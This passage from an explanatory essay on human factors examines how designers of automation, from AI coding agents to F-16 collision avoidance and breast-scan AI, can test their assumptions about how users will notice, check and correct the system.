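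An agent can also choose which actions to ask about by whether anyone can undo them. When Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents running on its models, 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would make about 8 requests per 1,000 actions, few enough for a person to investigate each one.

This leaves the user with a smaller but harder job. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and someone who has stopped reading routine commands will have had less practice when such a change comes up. Fewer requests would therefore make it more important to work regularly without the agent.

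Agents can also choose when to ask. Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The operator in Tempe took control within 3 seconds when her car alerted her, so people may respond well to an agent that asks at the right moment. But an agent has no reason to ask what "old branches" means if it doesn't detect that the phrase is ambiguous.

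## How assumptions about users can be tested before and after release

Anthropic tested how carefully people read an agent's requests by inserting a dangerous command into coding sessions, but by then many customers already depended on their own reading of such requests. A design team can start testing its assumptions before it has a product by studying the people who do the work now. It can then map what the work demands, predict the errors people will make, and watch representative users try the design.

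### Asking experts about a hard case

Cognitive task analysis is a group of methods for finding out what people notice, know and decide as they work. Experts often struggle to explain this in general terms because they do much of it without thinking. Interviewers using the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s, therefore ask about one difficult incident. The method builds on an older interview method described in *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. In the older method, interviewers typically pick a rare or very challenging event and talk to whoever made the main decisions.

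In a critical decision interview, the interviewer and the expert go through the incident several times:

1. They choose an incident in which the expert's skill made a difference.
2. The expert tells the story from beginning to end. The interviewer tells it back, and the expert corrects it.
3. They put the events on a timeline and mark the points where the expert made a decision or began to see the situation differently.
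4. At each of those points, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, expected and wanted to achieve, and which other options they considered.
5. The interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what a beginner would have done or what would have happened if one clue had been missing.

After the Lion Air flight that landed safely, the captain told an engineer about some alerts and a warning light. Interviewing the crew would probably also have revealed how long they took to see the pattern in the nose-down inputs, which Boeing had assumed pilots would readily recognise.

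The method depends on memory, and people who know how an incident ended tend to remember it as clearer than it was. Because interviewers choose unusual incidents, they also learn little about routine work. The designers of an AI that reads scans need to know how a radiologist reads the hundredth normal scan of the day, so they would also have to watch radiologists work.

### Mapping what the work demands

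Cognitive work analysis, developed by Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente, starts from the demands of the work instead of the habits of the people who do it now. Analysts first describe the workplace's purpose and equipment. They then work out which tasks arise, which strategies could accomplish them, how to divide the work among people and machines, and what skills the people will need.

The first stage links each purpose to the physical things that serve it. A reactor's cooling system must keep enough water around the core to cool the fuel, and that depends on particular pumps and valves. For each link, analysts can ask how operators would know that something had gone wrong. At Three Mile Island, they would have found that no instrument showed whether water covered the core. They could have found this without foreseeing a stuck valve, although the right question is easier to ask after an accident.

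The analysis shows what users need to know and do, but not whether they will do it. To judge that, the team has to consider how people make mistakes.

### Predicting errors

After the 737 MAX accidents, an industry working group wrote a procedure for testing assumptions about pilots, GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024). The team doing the analysis should include specialists in human factors, flying, system design and system safety. It first writes down its assumptions, including that even qualified, rested and alert pilots make errors. It then breaks the crew's work into tasks and checks each one against a list of possible errors, such as acting too early, in the wrong direction, on the wrong control or not at all.

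For each error, the team describes what would happen if nothing prevented or corrected it, and grades the result on the scale engineers use for equipment failures. It then does the same with the safeguards in place. Suppose a pilot enters the wrong heading after takeoff. Without safeguards, the aircraft could collide with another, which would be graded catastrophic. If the other pilot notices the mistake or a collision warning sounds, the crew may only have to make a hurried correction, which might be graded major.

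For errors in normal conditions, GAMA accepts a final grade of major or lower. If the grade is still hazardous or catastrophic, the designers have to add safeguards or show that the error is not "reasonably expected in service". A guard over a switch makes an error less likely, but it doesn't lower the grade because the consequences would be the same. The grades also show where the team needs the best evidence. A safeguard that reduces an error from catastrophic to major needs far more scrutiny than one that makes a minor error slightly less inconvenient.

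GAMA tells teams to assume that no validated method can reliably predict how likely a crew is to make errors, so its procedure doesn't use error probabilities like those in SPAR-H. This avoids false precision but leaves a lot to the team's judgement. To take credit for a safeguard, the team has to argue that the crew can and will use it in time without exceptional skill or alertness, which is itself an assumption about users, much like the one Boeing got wrong.

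The procedure is also weakest at assessing how crews respond to an equipment failure, which is what the MAX crews had to do. GAMA recommends considering one error at a time, and it sets no acceptable grade for errors made during that response because the failure already has its own grade. Teams must rely instead on the general rule that a system must give the crew enough information to act in time. GAMA's reasoning is sound, but a manufacturer could follow the procedure and still have no specific standard for the hardest cases.

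### Choosing people for the tests

Prediction can also catch errors that testing misses, because a rare error may never occur in a test, and a team that deliberately sets one up may alert the participants to it. But the team won't predict every error, so it still needs to put people in realistic situations and watch them. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) covers how to choose pilots for such tests.

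For certification tests, GAMA recommends three to five crews. They should include pilots with close to the minimum hours for the aircraft and, where practical, pilots with more than 3,000. Manufacturers should also look for pilots from at least two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds if those differences could affect the result. GAMA prefers pilots who fly for customers and ranks test pilots who work with the manufacturer's engineers last. Anyone who helped design the system or plan the test should not take part.

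The order is roughly reversed early in development, when engineers want people who know the system well. This is practical but risky, because a wrong assumption about ordinary pilots can go unnoticed until the design is expensive to change. GAMA recognises the problem and recommends involving customers' pilots early where possible.

Participants need enough training that nobody can blame a design problem on their lack of knowledge, but the training must not reveal what is being tested. A crew that has just spent an hour on one alert will expect it. If the test concerns only one pilot, the other can be a confederate who knows the script and keeps the scenario on course. Researchers also have to consider how the test could affect participants' later work. Pilots who practise the same failure repeatedly may carry the response over to an aircraft where it is wrong, or lose confidence after several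 demanding scenarios.

The advice is voluntary, and manufacturers, including Boeing, helped write it. Following it would still require much more than Boeing did when it tested MCAS. Those tests left out the alerts that a failed sensor would cause.

### Studying work that does not exist yet

New automation changes the job the team has been studying. A radiologist who used to search a whole image may start by checking marks a computer has placed on it, and interviews about the old job won't show how those marks change the search. *Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, a paper on AI in future French fighter aircraft, cites earlier work on how hard it is to represent activity with a system that does not exist.

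Before a system exists, designers can partly test their assumptions about users by imitating it. Volvo's researchers, for example, hid a driver in the back seat of a car that appeared to drive itself. A cognitive work analysis also helps because it maps the reasons for the work, such as why someone looks at a scan, and these stay the same when the tools change. But participants usually spend only hours with an imitation, and people may take months to develop shortcuts or stop checking the system's work.

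Cardosi and colleagues regard the results from even a realistic simulator as a best case, because participants know they are being watched, have usually just had training, and expect something to happen. Medical experiments have a similar problem. Two thirds of the cases in Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment were cancers, while in ordinary screening fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so people reading screening mammograms have much less reason to expect one.

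People don't always do better in tests than in real use. An online volunteer may take less care over a pretend decision than a professional would over a real one, and people using unfamiliar equipment may do worse than they will after a month. But if trained people who expect trouble fail to notice a fault, the team has little reason to hope that busy people who don't expect it will notice it.

### A worked example

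Suppose a company is developing an AI that marks suspicious areas on breast scans and gives each area a score from 0 to 100. A radiologist makes the final decision. The table adapts the idea of GAMA's error worksheet to the company's assumptions, using evidence from the experiments on medical AI.

| Assumption about radiologists | Evidence so far | Test that could refute it | Sign of failure in use | Design change |
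|---|---|---|---|---|
| They search unmarked areas as carefully as they would without the AI | Against: Taib and colleagues' readers had a median sensitivity of 39 percent for cancers the AI missed, compared with 71 percent without it | Radiologists read cancers the AI missed, with and without its help, mixed in with ordinary scans | More cancers appear later in women whose scans had no marks | Show the marks only after the radiologist records a first reading |
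| They dismiss false marks | Mixed: very experienced readers of brain scans did so, but inexperienced ones often did not | Junior and senior radiologists read healthy scans with false marks | Junior radiologists recall more healthy women | Show fewer marks, or have a senior colleague confirm recalls |
| They understand the score | Little: low scores may have reassured Taib and colleagues' readers | Radiologists estimate how many of 100 women with a given score have cancer | Hospitals treat the same score very differently | Replace the score with the share of such women who have cancer |
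| They have time to examine every mark | Partial: readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 on cases with none | Radiologists work a full session at their usual pace, with interruptions | Time spent on marked scans falls late in a shift | Limit the marks per scan or the scans per session |
| They notice if the AI starts to fail | Against: only 6 of 48 participants in the heart-sound experiment mentioned the decline unprompted | The AI gets worse during a simulated session without warning | Disagreements with the AI rise, but nobody reports a fault | Have the hospital track the AI's results automatically |

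The team should decide before each test what result would refute the assumption, such as a fall of more than five percentage points in sensitivity. Otherwise it can find a reason to dismiss any unfavorable result. Boeing kept its assumption about response times even after its own test pilot reacted slowly in 2012.

The evidence against the first and last assumptions is already strong enough that the company should change the design. It should then test the new version, because recording an answer first didn't protect participants in the heart-sound experiment and might not protect radiologists.

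GAMA's procedure is particularly helpful for the first row. The error is an incomplete task, because the radiologist examines only the marked areas. Without safeguards, a woman's cancer might go undiagnosed until it causes symptoms or she returns for her next screening. A second radiologist, whom the company might cite as a safeguard, offers much less protection than it seems if both radiologists see the same marks, because the same missing mark could mislead them both.

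### A system timed around its pilots

The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 measured what pilots do and built the result into the software. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and takes control when the pilot is about to fly into the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented or has lost consciousness in a hard turn. At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

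Earlier systems only warned the pilot. A Pentagon review in 2005 and 2006 found that numerous warning systems had not changed the rate of such accidents, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014). Disoriented pilots could not respond properly, and others switched the warnings off because of false alarms.

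The engineers therefore needed to know how late the system had to act to avoid annoying a pilot who was in control. In flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

Previous efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. The engineers found that time worked better, because pilots judged the danger by how long they had left to escape. A single equation approximated the results. A recovery would not be a nuisance if it began 1.5 seconds or less before the last moment when a hard pull-up would clear the ground. An alert pilot would normally have acted by then.

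This limit ruled out a warning, because earlier work had shown that even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least 2 seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery. A warning that left enough time to respond would therefore come at least half a second too early and be a nuisance. The engineers automated the recovery instead, which removed the pilot's reaction time.

The engineers could then use the 1.5 seconds to allow for inaccuracies in the map, the sensors and the predicted path. If those added up to 0.9 seconds, for example, the system could start its recovery 0.9 seconds before the last possible moment, which would still be late enough for the pilot. If they added up to 2 seconds, the engineers would have to improve the map or sensors, because starting that early would exceed the 1.5-second limit.

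Niedober and colleagues list three design principles for Auto-GCAS, a collision avoidance system, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and then it can't save anyone. Tests indicated that the system would still prevent 98 percent of collisions.

### How far pilots trusted it

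Fighter pilots might still have rejected a system that took control from them. Joseph Lyons, an Air Force researcher, told Air University that pilots "initially" did not really like the idea. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their own training.

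The engineers had a fairly good idea of what the test pilots wanted. Niedober and colleagues asked both groups to choose the highest level of automation they would accept on a ten-point scale. Eighty percent of the engineers and 65 percent of the pilots chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. When the engineers guessed how pilots would answer, 46 percent picked level 7, which was again the most common choice.

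Test pilots may not represent the pilots who fly the F-16 every day, so the researchers later studied those pilots too. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) describes a survey of 142 of them, which linked trust to factors in the pilot, the situation and what the pilot had learned about the system. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that, after the first year of the study, pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. They remained somewhat sceptical, and news of lives saved influenced their trust. They did not think an activation would damage a pilot's reputation, a concern that could have led them to switch the system off.

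The study also found a possible problem with the pilot's display, where two arrowheads move together as the aircraft approaches the point where Auto-GCAS would act. Test pilots had liked the arrowheads because they made the system predictable. But Ho and colleagues found that the arrowheads could change how pilots flew, since a pilot might use them to judge how much lower it was safe to go. The designers had based the system's timing on the assumption that pilots would fly as they had before, and a display that improves a pilot's mental model could undermine that assumption.

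These studies rely heavily on what pilots said, and the researchers had working relationships with the organisations behind the system. The record of rescues is stronger evidence that the system works. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that an executive at Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The US Navy plans to install automatic ground collision avoidance on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Rescues don't show whether pilots take more risks because of the system, so the Air Force would need to compare how pilots fly with and without it.

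### Cost and small samples

Auto-GCAS took three decades to reach ordinary squadrons. In 1996 the team had run out of Air Force resources for further development and had to look for partners abroad. The 1997 tests went ahead after Sweden joined. Few companies could afford to test one assumption by flying aircraft toward mountains. GAMA also accepts that cost, confidentiality and pilots' availability limit whom a manufacturer can recruit.

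A team can keep costs down by testing early and focusing on the assumptions that would do the most harm if wrong. Interviews and error analysis don't require a finished product. A paper sketch of a screen can reveal that radiologists misread a score, and changing the sketch costs almost nothing.

Small samples are a more serious difficulty. A test with five crews has a 97 percent chance of revealing a problem that affects half of all crews. The chance falls to 41 percent for a problem that affects one crew in ten, and to 5 percent for one that affects one in 100. Even if all five crews respond correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 45 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. No affordable simulator test could have shown that crews would fail to correct MCAS only once in 10,000 times, the rate that Boeing's grade of "major" could require.

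Such tests are much better at refuting an assumption than at confirming one. If one of five qualified crews misreads an alert, and the researchers can see why other crews would too, the designers have learned enough to change the alert. GAMA says that tests should explain how an error happened rather than estimate its probability. This is reasonable as long as the manufacturer doesn't then present five successes as proof of safety. Where a single human error could cause a catastrophe, it is better to change the design so that it doesn't depend on a success rate nobody can measure.

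### Results tied to one task

A result from one task may not apply to another. Auto-GCAS's 1.5 seconds describe pilots avoiding the ground, and would tell a designer nothing about how long a radiologist needs to question a mark. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) treats this as a reason to be specific. It applies the word "automated" to tasks instead of whole aircraft, and sorts automation by what the pilot has to do:

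- **Assistive** automation helps the pilot do the task.
- **Supervised** automation does the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over.
- **Alternative** automation needs no supervision while it is operating, but the pilot does the task in conditions it can't handle.
- **Autonomous** automation does the task in all conditions, and the pilot has no means of doing it.

Sorting tasks this way forces designers to state what they expect of people. An AI that marks scans for a radiologist to read would be assistive. If a hospital let the same software clear low-risk scans without anyone reading them, it would be closer to alternative automation, and tests of how well radiologists use the marks would no longer show whether the arrangement was safe.

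Testing tasks separately can miss problems that arise when people have to manage them together. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of a pilot's automated tasks can become a significant risk. The MAX crews had to deal with automatic trim, airspeed alerts and a stall warning at once. Tests of each one alone could have gone well without showing how hard it was to handle all three.

### When the AI changes

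Companies can update AI models far more often than manufacturers redesign a cockpit, and each update may change the mistakes that users have to catch. A test of average accuracy may not reveal this change. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and radiologists find 7 of those 10. An updated version also misses 10, but different ones, and radiologists find only 3 of them. If radiologists accept all the AI's correct marks, the number of cancers that both miss rises from 3 to 7, although the AI's sensitivity is still 90 percent.

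A company can reduce the problem by keeping a fixed set of test scans and comparing each new version's mistakes with the old one's. If the new mistakes are of the same kind, earlier tests with radiologists probably still apply. If they differ, the company should repeat those tests on the affected scans before releasing the update. This is harder for a chatbot because nobody can list everything people will ask it, but a company can still repeat its tests on the uses that would do the most harm.

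Users change even if the software doesn't. A radiologist who checks every mark the software makes in the first week may check very few after a year in which it makes no serious mistakes. No test before release can cover that year, so the company also has to monitor how people use the software afterwards.

### Monitoring after release

In its framework, the FAA asks designers and operators to monitor flights for conditions the designers did not foresee, learn from them and reduce the risk. The FAA recognises that automation rests on assumptions about pilots, and that the usual methods for assessing failures do not consider the range of pilots' behaviour. But the framework is a set of principles, which the FAA calls an initial step, and it doesn't specify what to measure or what result should lead to a redesign.

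The most important outcomes are often too rare or too slow to appear to give early warning of a problem. In the Swedish screening trial, about 1.76 women per 1,000 in the group without AI had a cancer diagnosed between screenings. At that rate, a hospital that screened 10,000 women a year would expect about 18 such cancers. If the rate rose by a fifth, it would expect about 21, but chance alone produces larger differences than that. The cancers might also take a year or two to appear.

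The hospital therefore needs earlier signs, such as how long radiologists spend on unmarked scans or how often they disagree with the AI. These can mislead too, because radiologists may read faster as they become more skilled. Adding a few scans with known cancers that the AI misses would give a clearer answer, provided the hospital keeps them separate from patients' records.

GAMA considers experience in service one of the most valuable sources of information about a design, and also recommends studying incidents involving other manufacturers' aircraft. It notes that the people who collect safety reports often work separately from the engineers who design the product. A lack of reports proves little, since crews may not report an error or may describe it wrongly.

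Monitoring also fails if nobody with the power to change the design acts on it. Uber treated the phone use it caught as a problem with individual operators, and a warning from an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox never reached Three Mile Island. A company that monitors its users therefore needs to decide in advance who will receive the results and what evidence would require that person to change or withdraw the product.
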